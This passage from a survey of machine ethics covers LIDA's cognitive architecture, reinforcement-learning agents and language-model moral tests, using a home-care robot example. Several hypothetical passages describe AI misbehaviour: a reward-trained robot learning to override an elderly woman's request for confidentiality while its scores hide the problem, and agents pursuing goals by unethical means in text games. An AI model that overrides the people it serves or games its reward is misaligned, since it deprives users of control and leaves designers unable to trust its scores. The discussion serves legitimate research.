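LIDA is a computational version of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988 to explain what consciousness does in human thinking. The theory holds that the nervous system contains many specialised processes that run in parallel, most of them unconsciously. Some interpret sensory input. Others form coalitions around particular parts of that interpretation and compete for attention. The winning coalition's content occupies the global workspace, and the system broadcasts it to all the other processes so that any of them can help deal with it.

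Suppose someone reading a novel smells smoke. If the smell wins the competition, it is broadcast to the processes that handle memory and movement, so she can remember the pan she left on the stove and walk to the kitchen. Baars's theory counts the broadcast content as conscious at least in the functional sense that the whole system can use it, which is a separate question from whether it feels like anything.

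### One cycle in the living room

LIDA runs in cycles of sensing, attending and acting. Each takes roughly 300 milliseconds in humans, on the model's estimate, and a new one begins before the last has finished, so there are five to ten a second. If the 82-year-old woman's robot ran on LIDA, one cycle might go like this:

1. The camera and microphone deliver their data, and simple detectors respond to edges, colours and sounds.
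2. The detectors activate nodes in perceptual memory, a network whose nodes stand for objects, people, categories and feelings. Nodes that are active enough, such as "tablet", "bruise" and "curtains", make up what the robot perceives.
3. These nodes enter a working memory and call up related memories, such as the reminder the robot gave at nine last night.
4. Small programs called codelets combine all this into a model of the situation. One of them might connect the tablets on the carpet with last night's reminder to form "possible missed dose".
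5. Attention codelets, each of which looks for its own kind of content, form coalitions around parts of the model. One coalition might contain the pills and the missed dose, another the bruise, and another the uncleaned half of the carpet. The most active coalition wins.
6. LIDA broadcasts the winning content, mainly to procedural memory. This holds schemes, each consisting of a context, an action and an expected result.
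7. Schemes whose context fits the broadcast become candidates, and LIDA chooses one action. If the pills have won, the robot might stop its brush.

Only one coalition wins in each cycle, so the robot can't respond to everything at once. But once it has dealt with the pills, the coalition about them weakens, and the one about the bruise may win a later cycle. The robot could attend to all the important facts within a second or two.

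This process also avoids a limitation of Berberich and Diepold's saliency map, which can highlight only what is in an image. LIDA's coalitions compete within a model of the situation, which can include the woman's words and the robot's memories. LIDA's memory for events can also register that it has no answer, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. This might help a robot realise that it doesn't know whether the woman took replacement tablets.

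The robot can still miss the problem if the pills activate only the node for crumbs, or if no codelet connects them with a missed dose.

### Values and feelings

Wallach and colleagues apply the model to six areas of moral decision making: values, rules, the start of deliberation, its end, imagination, and learning from results. Values come from associating feelings with objects, people or situations. Each feeling has its own node in perceptual memory and is always positive or always negative. The node's activation represents how strong the feeling is at that moment. When a feeling and a perception occur in the same cycle, a link can form between them. The link soon fades unless it comes to attention, which strengthens it.

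Feelings influence the robot's choice at two points. They add activation to any coalition they belong to, and if that coalition wins, they also make the robot more likely to select schemes that include the same feeling in their context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coalition for the uncleaned carpet has an activation of 0.6 and the one for the pills has 0.3, so the robot keeps cleaning. If the robot has learned to associate missed medicine with concern, and concern adds 0.4, the coalition for the pills wins by 0.7 to 0.6, even though the camera image is the same.

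*Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture* (Madl and Franklin, 2015) gives an example for Care-O-bot, a robot that assists elderly and disabled people. One detector would activate a "concern" node in response to quick, uncontrolled downward movement, and another would activate the same node in response to a cry for help. If the node became active enough, it would win the competition for broadcast and the robot would call the emergency services. This could work well for falls in front of the robot. But the robot wouldn't respond to a bruise from a fall in another room unless a designer had linked bruises to concern or the robot had learned the link from experience.

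Learned feelings can also direct attention to the wrong things. Wallach and colleagues point out that negative feelings may attach automatically to people outside an agent's own group, which is how prejudices form. A robot could learn to treat a visitor's accent as more alarming than the woman's bruise. Wallach and colleagues therefore want a hybrid design, in which principles correct the agent's bottom-up tendencies.

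### Rules, proposals and objections

LIDA stores rules in its memory for general facts and recalls one when something in working memory is associated with it. In Wallach and colleagues' example, an employee feels the urge to copy Photoshop from an office computer to a home computer. Copying is associated with stealing, so LIDA recalls "thou shalt not steal", and an attention codelet forms a coalition around the objection. The rule affects the decision if this coalition wins a broadcast.

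LIDA recalls rules by association, so it doesn't have to search through every rule and avoids one form of the frame problem. But, as with Delphi, the robot first has to recognise the pills as medicine, because vacuuming alone has no obvious association with rules about other people's medicine.

With repetition, a rule can turn into a habit. LIDA forms a new perceptual node, such as "don't copy software if you don't have a licence for it", and links it to negative feelings. The node then inhibits the proposal to copy software before it comes up. Permitted actions can become habits too, but only after the agent has deliberated about them at least once.

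Most decisions, including most moral ones, take a single cycle. Longer deliberation usually begins when a situation is new, or seems new, so that no learned response fits it. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but novelty is a poor guide to moral importance. A new lampshade would be novel but morally unimportant. The robot has vacuumed this carpet many times, so its usual response will seem to fit even when the woman's tablets are on the floor. If she drops them every night, they will become less novel each morning even as the danger grows.

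Once deliberation begins, LIDA follows an idea from the psychologist William James, who described decisions as a contest between proposals and objections. Attention codelets act as proposers, objectors and supporters, and each needs to win a broadcast to have any effect. A timekeeper codelet limits how long the deliberation lasts. The table shows how the robot might deliberate about the pills, using invented times.

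| Content of the broadcast | Effect on the timer |
| --- | --- |
| Proposal: telephone the daughter | Starts at 3 seconds |
| Objection: the woman asked the robot not to tell her | Stops and resets |
| Proposal: ask the woman whether she took her tablets | Starts again at 2.5 seconds |
| Support: only she knows whether she took replacements | Restarts at 2 seconds |
| No further objection | Runs out, and the robot asks her |

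Each restart is shorter than the last, so objections have less time to arrive. Proposers, objectors and supporters also lose activation each time they win, which makes them less likely to repeat themselves. If there is a deadline, a codelet that draws attention to it becomes more active as the deadline approaches. A strong objection can outlast a weak proposal and force the agent to find a better one, but under time pressure the agent may decide while some objections remain.

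This brings deliberation to an end, but an objection's activation doesn't measure its merit. The woman's request for secrecy would lose activation each time it came up, even if it was still unanswered. If designers had rewarded the robot heavily for clean carpets, the proposal to continue might outlast every objection. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that LIDA is "morally neutral" in itself and could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs.

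### Imagining outcomes and learning from them

An agent can also try out actions in working memory before performing them. Wallach and colleagues imagine an architect who has to fit a house onto a wooded plot while saving as many trees as possible. The architect can arrange the rooms mentally, judge each plan by practical, aesthetic and moral criteria, and reject the bad ones before anyone cuts down a tree. The robot might build a scenario in which it telephones the daughter, and this might prompt the objection that her mother would stop confiding in it.

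Simulating a dilemma takes time and requires some ability to predict what people will think and feel, which the 2010 version of LIDA had no component for. Madl and Franklin suggest limiting the length of a simulation and the number of people in it, and having the robot fall back on learned feelings when a dilemma exceeds those limits. This is sensible, though the robot would then rely on its quick reactions in the most complicated cases.

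After acting, LIDA compares the result with its prediction. An expectation codelet, created together with the action, brings any discrepancy to attention, and the agent becomes more or less likely to act the same way again. If the woman says that she dropped the pills but took others, the robot can learn that tablets on the floor don't always mean a missed dose. A problem the robot never noticed is much harder to learn from. If it mistakes the pills for crumbs and vacuums them up, the carpet will be clean, as it predicted, so it will have no discrepancy to learn from unless somebody tells it what happened or it later connects the woman's illness with that morning's cleaning.

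### What was built

LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for US sailors at the end of their tours of duty. LIDA itself was unfinished in 2010, with some parts running and others existing only as designs. Wallach and colleagues' account of how it would make moral decisions consisted of hypotheses about what a finished system could do, and they reported no moral test of LIDA.

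Some of the missing parts matter a great deal for noticing moral problems. The group had designed ways for LIDA to learn to recognise things, remember events and perform tasks. It also planned attentional learning, through which the agent would learn what to attend to, but had not designed it. A LIDA robot could therefore strengthen its feelings about bruises but could not yet create an attention codelet to look for them.

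No one had designed attention codelets for morally relevant information either. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach and colleagues suggest that thousands of codelets could search for such information, including people's facial expressions and tones of voice. They count it as an advantage that nobody has to specify the relevant considerations in advance, but they also say that somebody would need to design the codelets. A designer who writes a codelet for injuries has already specified injuries as a relevant consideration. Codelets do have the smaller advantage of making it easy to add considerations later. Attentional learning might eventually remove the need to specify them in advance.

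Madl and Franklin went further in 2015 with a simulation, which Hajdas (2025) describes in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The agent cared for simulated patients. While feeding one, it might hear an urgent or a non-urgent call, and it had to decide whether to finish before responding. This is a fair, if simple, example of one consideration displacing another. But Hajdas found no reported evaluation beyond the existence of the simulation, and the deliberation with proposers and objectors was not yet fully integrated.

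Madl and Franklin also proposed a way to extend such a robot safely. Developers would write a moral test for each function before adding it, then rerun all the tests after every change. Suppose they taught the robot to recharge when its battery was low, and in a test where someone had fallen, it went to its charger instead of helping. Developers would then find the problem before the robot was used in a home. Madl and Franklin also suggested running the tests during use and switching the robot off if it fails one, but a person who has fallen might be better off with a faulty robot than with one that is switched off.

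LIDA has not become a standard basis for moral machines. Hajdas reviewed nine attempts to implement moral reasoning in cognitive architectures, and no two used the same architecture. In a dissertation, Kugele later developed an implementation of LIDA that combines neural networks with symbolic methods. It focuses on perception, choosing and learning actions, and reasoning with mental images. A moral agent could use all of these, but the project had no specifically moral aim.

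### Does importance have to be felt?

Some philosophers would object that attaching a number to a node labelled "concern" doesn't make a robot concerned. In 2008, Steve Torrance described an "organic view", which holds that only biological organisms can be genuinely conscious and that agents without feelings lack the empathy that moral agency requires. If this view is right, a LIDA robot might give a bruise high priority but would not understand why the bruise matters, since nothing matters to the robot.

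In their 2011 article, Wallach and colleagues take this view seriously but deny that every moral problem requires empathy. They argue that functional consciousness can handle much of what moral decisions require. An agent in a complex environment has to recognise that a situation is morally significant, separate essential information from the rest, and estimate whether it knows enough. Bringing together information from many sources over several cycles helps with all three. Wallach has also suggested that consciousness evolved partly for this purpose. For example, an animal that sees a predator in the distance may have no ready response. If it keeps watching, it may discover that the predator has just eaten, and go back to feeding its young.

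The reply is more convincing about what happens after the broadcast than about noticing itself. In LIDA, coalitions compete before the broadcast, in a part of the cycle that the theory counts as unconscious. The coalition containing the bruise wins because the bruise is linked to concern, and the broadcast then lets the rest of the system respond. Noticing therefore depends mostly on the artificial feelings, and Wallach and colleagues were unsure whether a symbol or formula without any bodily feeling could influence a decision as fully as a real feeling does.

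Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues offer a possible answer, which is to ground a robot's morality in internal values that arise from its own body and let it learn moral emotions by observing others. Its feelings would then have some connection to its needs. But a household robot needs a charged battery and cool motors, which are not much like an elderly woman's needs, so it would probably have to learn most of what it knows about bruises from people's reactions.

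How much this matters depends on what the robot is supposed to do. Wallach and colleagues concede that if the organic view is correct, silicon-based agents will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy", in which a machine works out what someone feels without sharing it. That could be enough to make the robot stop and ask about the pills, but it may be less adequate for comforting her if she starts to cry.

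Lack of feeling might also make a robot worse at noticing unfamiliar signs. A neighbour who cares about the woman might worry because her telephone never rings, even without having learned any link between telephones and neglect. A robot with a fixed set of detectors would miss this. If robots continued to miss such signs however much they learned, that would support the objection that lack of feeling limits what they notice. If they learned to notice them, functional morality would be enough for this task, though Torrance could still deny that the robots were moral agents.

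### The argument from the halting problem

A different objection applies to all bottom-up machines, whether or not they have feelings. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) starts from Alan Turing's 1936 work on the limits of computation. The halting problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. No program can do this correctly for every program and every input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

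Passamonti's argument has five premises:

1. Artificial agents are subject to the same limits as Turing machines, the idealised computers in Turing's work.
2. Moral reasoning means determining whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with all the agent's earlier moral commitments.
3. A moral agent must be able to make new decisions in all circumstances and within the time available.
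4. People can't understand a moral knowledge base acquired bottom-up well enough to know whether the machine will always reach a decision.
5. Because of the halting problem, no separate "Moral Checking Machine" could determine this with certainty either.

Passamonti concludes that bottom-up machines cannot be moral agents. In the accompanying thought experiment, a military drone has already decided to strike enemy aircraft at a base when it detects civilians nearby. It begins to reconsider, but the calculation never ends, so the drone carries out the strike without having decided that the civilians' deaths were acceptable.

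The argument draws too much from Turing's result, which rules out a checker that works for all programs. One can still prove that a particular program will stop. Guarini's network, for example, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each phrase and then outputs a verdict. What it learned in training is hard to interpret, so people may not be able to predict the verdict, but they can predict when it will arrive. The fourth premise confuses being unable to predict what a program will output with being unable to predict whether it will stop.

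Designers can also guarantee that deliberation ends by limiting its time. LIDA's shrinking timer was meant to do something like this, but it doesn't guarantee a decision. An objection stops the timer, and if no supporter or new proposal restarts it, the deliberation can lapse. Wallach and colleagues planned a supervising process that would end long deliberations by choosing an option, but had not implemented it. An ordinary clock would be enough. If the robot has to stop moving and ask for help after deliberating for three seconds, it will do so even if its calculation would otherwise have run forever.

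People also act before they have answered every objection, and sometimes they freeze, which counts against the reply Passamonti could make that an action forced by a clock is not a moral decision. Passamonti's claim that a human operator in the drone case would always make a new decision, even if only to continue, seems optimistic. The consistency requirement is also too strict, because it might rule out all humans as moral agents too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains that humans can't check all their beliefs for consistency, and that some philosophers therefore reject complete consistency as a standard.

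The drone example does identify a practical danger, because a machine may still be carrying out its previous decision while it deliberates. A vacuuming robot moving at 30 centimetres a second will travel 90 centimetres during a three-second deliberation, which may be far enough to reach the pills. It should stop moving before it starts to deliberate.

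## Simulated agents that learn from reward and example

LIDA's designers meant it to learn from the results of its actions, but they reported no test of whether it could learn anything moral that way. Other researchers have run such tests on much simpler simulated agents, usually with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, that rates each result. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, but it gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time.

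Training simulated agents by reward and example is the most literal form of the bottom-up approach, and machine ethicists took it up late. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) explains that earlier reviews tended to leave out such agents because most of the studies are recent.

### Virtues in BridgeWorld

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022), Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, put 100 agents into a simulated world called BridgeWorld. They live on a central island with no food, and every day each crosses one of four bridges to an outer island to look for some. Food grows on only one outer island at a time. An agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the sea while crossing, and it drowns unless another agent on the same bridge rescues it. Agents can also starve.

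Three kinds of request give the agents something to decide. They can tell the truth or lie when another agent asks where the food is, rescue a fallen agent or ignore it, and share food with a beggar or keep it. Honesty governs the first choice, courage the second and generosity the third. Aristotle thought of a virtue as a mean between two vices, so Stenseke represents each one as a number from −1 to +1. Courage, for example, runs from cowardice to recklessness. A rescue works like this, with illustrative values:

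1. An agent falls in, and the simulation draws a stream level between −1 and +1, say 0.3. Higher levels are more dangerous.
2. A passing agent with a courage of 0.5 attempts a rescue because 0.5 is more than 0.3. An agent with a courage of 0.2 would have walked on.
3. The attempt either saves the fallen agent or drowns both. At this stream level it succeeds 35 per cent of the time.
4. If the attempt raised the rescuer's score, its courage goes up by 0.1. If the attempt lowered the score, its courage goes down by 0.1.

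The score depends on what Stenseke chose to reward. Selfish agents lose points for rescuing or sharing. A second type gains points when other agents praise it and loses points when they blame it, and a third combines selfish and selfless rewards. In some runs, agents could also learn from exemplars by comparing themselves with a random agent of the same type and copying its virtues if it had a higher score. The death rates in the table, measured after 1,000 days and averaged over ten runs, are useful only for comparison.

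| What the agents were rewarded for | Death rate | Death rate with exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Selfish actions | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Actions that others praise | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mix of selfish and selfless actions | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Praise helped surprisingly little, and Stenseke thinks this is because it encouraged reckless self-sacrifice. The arithmetic supports this. An agent that attempts every rescue succeeds half the time on average, and two agents die in each failure, so there is an average of one death per fall, the same as if nobody helped. An agent that attempts a rescue only when the odds are better than even reduces the average to 0.75. Exemplars made the selfish agents worse because each agent picked its exemplars by their scores, so copying spread whatever already scored well.

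Stenseke's general design starts with a network that determines whether a situation calls for a virtue, and which one. The companion robot needs this ability, but the agents in BridgeWorld don't have to use it. The program always matches a cry for help with courage and begging with generosity. The agents learned how to respond to moral situations that the program had already identified.

### Starting from a practice

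Stenseke's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, argues that developers should build moral machines bottom-up, with attention to "the moral and non-moral aspects of the human practices" in which the machines will work. The thesis describes morality as multifaceted, contentious and hard, which makes it difficult to derive a design from a general theory. A designer who starts from a particular practice has fewer questions to settle. The BridgeWorld article similarly argues that the virtues a machine needs depend on its role, so a self-driving truck does not need the same ones as a companion robot for children.

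The practice for the 82-year-old woman's robot is home care. The robot's designers could watch what good carers check on a morning visit and when they ring the family, and learn ordinary facts such as where people keep their tablets. They would probably learn about dropped pills and bruises before writing any reward, which is a considerable advantage, but they would miss whatever the carers overlooked.

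"Bottom-up" here describes where designers get their ideas, and a machine built this way could still have fixed values. In BridgeWorld, as Stenseke says, the values come from the top down and the agents learn from experience how to act on them.

### When the reward changes

Practices also change, and a machine that has stopped learning will not adapt. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) therefore designed two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, that never stop learning. They tested the algorithms in a simulated neighbourhood that shares electricity from a hydroelectric plant and usually has too little. Each agent manages a household, an office or a school. It receives 11 numbers, such as the hour, the energy available and the charge in its battery, and decides on six amounts, including how much electricity to consume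 and how much to buy.

Both algorithms build on Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every action, it updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, and r is the reward. The last term is the value of the best action in the next situation, s′. α sets how quickly estimates change, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. A table needs a limited number of rows, but situations described by 11 continuously varying numbers almost never repeat exactly. QSOM therefore uses self-organising maps, small neural networks that group similar inputs. The best version sorted situations into 144 types and actions into nine. QDSOM uses a kind of map designed to respond better to sudden changes. Programmers often reduce α over time so that behaviour settles, but Chaput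 and colleagues kept α constant so that behaviour could change again.

The maps group situations by numerical similarity, which may not match moral similarity. If a small numerical difference between two situations mattered a great deal morally, a map could still put them into one type, and the agent would treat them alike.

Chaput and colleagues wrote seven reward functions:

- Equity rewards an agent for making comfort more equal across the neighbourhood.
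- Over-consumption rewards it for limiting excessive use of energy.
- Comfort rewards it for meeting its own building's needs.
- A weighted sum counts over-consumption for 0.8 and comfort for 0.2.
- A product multiplies those two scores.
- One changing reward starts with over-consumption and adds equity after 2,000 steps.
- Another does the same and then adds comfort after 6,000 steps.

The equity and over-consumption rewards compare the neighbourhood with how it would have been if the agent had not acted, so an agent gets credit only for its own contribution. The product prevents an agent from making up for a low score on one measure with a high score on another. If an agent scores 0.9 on over-consumption and 0.1 on comfort, its reward is 0.74 with the sum but only 0.09 with the product.

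The table shows average scores, with a maximum of 1, for the reward that changes twice. DDPG and MADDPG are established algorithms that use deep neural networks.

| Neighbourhood and energy needs | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 buildings, average day | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 100 buildings, average day | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 26 buildings, full year | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
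| 100 buildings, full year | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM came first in all four. DDPG did about as well as QSOM in most of the tests that rewarded only low consumption, so QSOM's advantage was clearest when the reward changed. Chaput and colleagues caution that they tested the algorithms only on this task.

The first change may not have tested the agents much. Agents can satisfy the over-consumption reward by using almost nothing, which would leave everyone about equally uncomfortable and so satisfy equity too. Adding comfort is a better test because it conflicts with what the agents learned first. In both cases, though, a programmer decided that the neighbourhood's values had changed and rewrote the formula. The agents had no way to discover such a change from the neighbourhood.

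### Learning when to follow rules

An agent can also learn which decision-making method to use. In *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) describe a system that learns how much to rely on moral rules and how much on weighing good and bad consequences. They modelled it on people, who use both, and a large online experiment on human moral learning confirmed the model's predictions.

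*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 people that show how this learning works. Participants faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each, one option followed a moral rule and the other followed cost-benefit reasoning. Participants chose an option and read what happened before moving on to the next dilemma. For one group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, while for the other group the outcomes were reversed.

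In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52 to 68 per cent when it led to good results, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent when it led to bad ones. One of the models that Maier and colleagues tested stores a value, Q, for each way of deciding:

Q ← Q + α (m − Q)

Here m is how morally right or wrong the person judges the decision once its results are known. Suppose the companion robot weighs the costs and benefits, phones the daughter, and causes a bitter quarrel. A low m would reduce the value of cost-benefit reasoning, so next time the robot would be more likely to follow its rule about keeping confidences.

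Another model, which estimates each method's chance of a good result, fitted most participants better when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded. When rules succeeded, more participants seemed to learn only whether it was better to act or to do nothing. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because there is one cost-benefit method but many different rules. What participants learned also affected real donations. In the second experiment, they divided £200 between a charity for conventional medical research and one promoting trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the second charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the others.

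This is good evidence about people, but the feedback value m came from participants who could already tell a good outcome from a bad one. A machine would need somebody to supply it. The dilemmas also stated both options, so participants did not have to notice the conflict.

Murdoch said that people can choose only within the world they see, and what they notice seems to limit their moral learning too. According to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Falk Lieder, selective attention controls what people learn from the consequences of their decisions. People who attend to how their past actions affected distant others learn to take those others more into account.

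### What the reward leaves out

All these agents share the difficulty that their reward already determines what matters. In BridgeWorld, lying sends a hungry agent to the wrong island. But a selfish agent scores the same whether it lies or tells the truth, so it learns nothing about honesty, no matter how many others starve.

*A computational theory of learning moral weights* uses reinforcement learning to model how agents learn whose welfare counts. Its simulated agents give more weight to a stakeholder if considering that stakeholder's welfare led to better results than they expected, and less if it led to worse ones. In the model, markets reward cooperation with strangers, while other settings reward exploiting them. These different rewards were enough to reproduce some real differences between communities, including how often people in 188 Italian municipalities returned lost letters.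 An agent that learns this way can also learn to disregard strangers because it is rewarded for doing so, even though its actions hurt them just as much.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that whether a way of acting is good, right or fitting has little to do with whether it maximises expected reward, unless the reward is itself moral.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) compares ways to reduce harm in text-based games, where an agent can pursue its goals by unethical means. Designers can penalise the agent for harm during training, or they can adjust a trained agent's choices during play. The second method reduced ethical violations and let designers control different kinds of violation separately. It is practical because it requires no retraining, but it still targets kinds of wrongdoing that people identified beforehand.

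A feature that predicts reward can affect what an agent learns even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose the designers reward the companion robot for the woman's health at the end of each simulated month. Tablets on the carpet would often precede illness, so the robot could learn to stop for them even though nobody had mentioned them. This is an advantage of rewarding broad outcomes. But keeping her secret does nothing for her health, and telling her daughter might improve it. The robot would learn to override her request, and its excellent scores would give the designers no sign of the problem.

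### Features that nobody listed

Designers could instead let the robot learn from people, who respond to many things they would never think to list. Chaput and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Wu and Lin that adds a second reward for behaving like the average person in a set of recordings. Chaput and colleagues point out that people sometimes drive too fast or act out of spite, so somebody has to check the recordings.

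Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a game in which they made onion soup for points. Players could give up time to pass onions to another player whose own supply was further away. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. Agents trained on the Latino participants' play also shared more than agents trained on the White participants' play. The agents differed in the same way in six new kitchens and in a different task, where they could give money to a poorer agent.

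The agents learned how much people valued helping without anyone specifying the amount. But Oliveira and colleagues designed the features by hand, including whether there was an onion on the bridge between the kitchens and whether the other player was holding one. For the money task, they also told the agent that onions and money were both resources. If the robot learned this way from recordings of carers but had no feature for bruises, it would detect only an unexplained pause when a carer stopped to look at one.

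Conitzer and colleagues answered the objection that a machine can be no better than the people it learns from, but the objection also applies to learning from exemplars. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) offers a partial answer, again in a simulated kitchen. All its example chefs were selfish or slightly hostile to their teammates. The method separates what each chef wants from how much it values its teammate's success, so designers can increase the value placed on the teammate's success and produce a helpful partner. This partner is better than the chefs it learned from, but only in altruism, which the designers had already put into the model.

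Human feedback provides the clearest case of an unlisted feature influencing training. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), people rated the decisions of a simulated driving agent that was supposed to choose by outcomes. The raters favoured apparent heroism instead, and their preference shaped the agent's training. The agent learned to swerve left in every situation, and its accuracy levelled off near 50 per cent. With a reward based directly on outcomes, it reached 90.3 per cent.

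So feedback can teach an agent something that nobody wrote down, but in this case the designers didn't want it. Even this evidence is a little unclear, because the same paper also attributes the behaviour to noise in the ratings, and constantly swerving left isn't clearly a heroic act. The method also depends on what raters notice. Raters who see only a clean carpet at the end of the morning will reward a robot that vacuumed up the pills.

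None of these experiments required an agent to discover that an ordinary task had become a moral one. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) propose training that might. Their model is the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who earns a salary by checking documents correctly. Moral problems emerge gradually from this routine. After about 30 travellers, for example, a spy asks to be let in to help overthrow a corrupt government. Vishwanath and colleagues would encourage virtues by changing the agent's learning objective to favour certain behaviour, without designing a special reward. Somebody would still have to choose that behaviour, but the agent, like the vacuuming robot, would start with a job that nobody had described as a moral problem.

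## Language models asked to find what matters in a story

Someone had to decide what to reward before the simulated agents could learn anything. Large language models start by learning from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as novels, advice columns and nursing manuals, and much of it records what people worried about and why. A model trained on such text may connect a bruise with a fall even though no designer entered bruises as a feature, which would greatly help the 82-year-old woman's robot. Since 2025, researchers have tested more directly how well these models pick out what matters, though mostly in written stories.

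### How a language model learns what matters

Developers usually train a model in three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text, over and over, across an enormous collection of human writing. A story about tablets on an old woman's carpet is more likely to continue with a question about her medicine than with a remark about the curtains, so a model that has picked up this connection predicts better.
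2. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question and doesn't just continue the text.
3. In the feedback stage, people compare pairs of replies, and a second program learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards replies that this program scores highly. A language model can also make the comparisons, following written principles.

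Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that many researchers expected to have to either program in a moral theory or find some way for machines to learn values from people's choices. The three stages turned out to be enough for "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning". Delphi's developers had thought that models would also need a moral textbook.

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care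 includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone intends.

A model trained on human text and then on such a document is a hybrid. The Spec requires a model to minimise harm, but it can't list every form harm might take, just as rules for noticing can't cover every case. The model has to learn from the human text that two pale discs on a carpet may mean a missed dose. What the model notices becomes more important as a company relies more on its judgement and less on detailed instructions.

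The hybrid also makes it harder to say who decided which features count. The company chose the five values, and the people who compared replies rewarded some concerns more than others. But perhaps nobody decided that bruises matter. Millions of writers mentioned bruises when they had a reason to, and the model learned from the pattern.

Stating a principle doesn't guarantee that a model applies it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A model also gets no practice at finding a moral problem from an example that names it.

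A language model's stated values can be a poor guide to its judgements of particular cases. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Research, a laboratory at the Australian National University, describes a test in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered two moral questionnaires, one about abstract values and the other about concrete cases. Each model was fairly consistent within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their judgements of cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

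### What a written vignette gives away

Most tests of moral ability in language models start after somebody has already identified what matters morally in the situation. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated this ability. All but one required the model to give verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with some reference answer. Twenty-three dealt with moral sensitivity, though some of these only checked whether verdicts changed when the story did. Three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information, and five used material other than text.

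Snoswell and colleagues judge that only one paper, which used text-based adventure games, gave models a raw stream of information in which they had to find the moral issues themselves. They describe the usual practice as "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model" and then testing it on the rest. The 99 per cent is not a measured figure, but the complaint is fair.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, identify five ways in which a vignette marks its moral features in advance. A vignette about the living room could do all five:

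- The writer keeps only details of obvious moral importance, such as the missed dose and the request for secrecy.
- The wording carries a judgement. "She hides her missed medication" points to a problem in a way that "two pale discs lie on the carpet" does not.
- The story takes the form of a dilemma and usually ends with a question that forces a choice, such as "Should the robot tell her daughter?"
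- The writer leaves out things that might catch the eye but don't matter, such as the weather, the furnishings and the green curtains.
- Readers expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant, so they assume that whatever remains in the story matters.

The last of these is the hardest to remove. If a writer adds green curtains to a story, a reader may reasonably wonder why they are there. Nobody put the curtains in the woman's living room to make a point, so their appearance in a camera image doesn't suggest that they matter. Irrelevant detail may therefore mislead a model more in a story than in an image of a room.

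### Two sets of twelve stories

Kilov and colleagues divide moral competence into five skills: finding the relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and identifying what further information would help. They tested six language models on all five, first with published vignettes and then with new ones.

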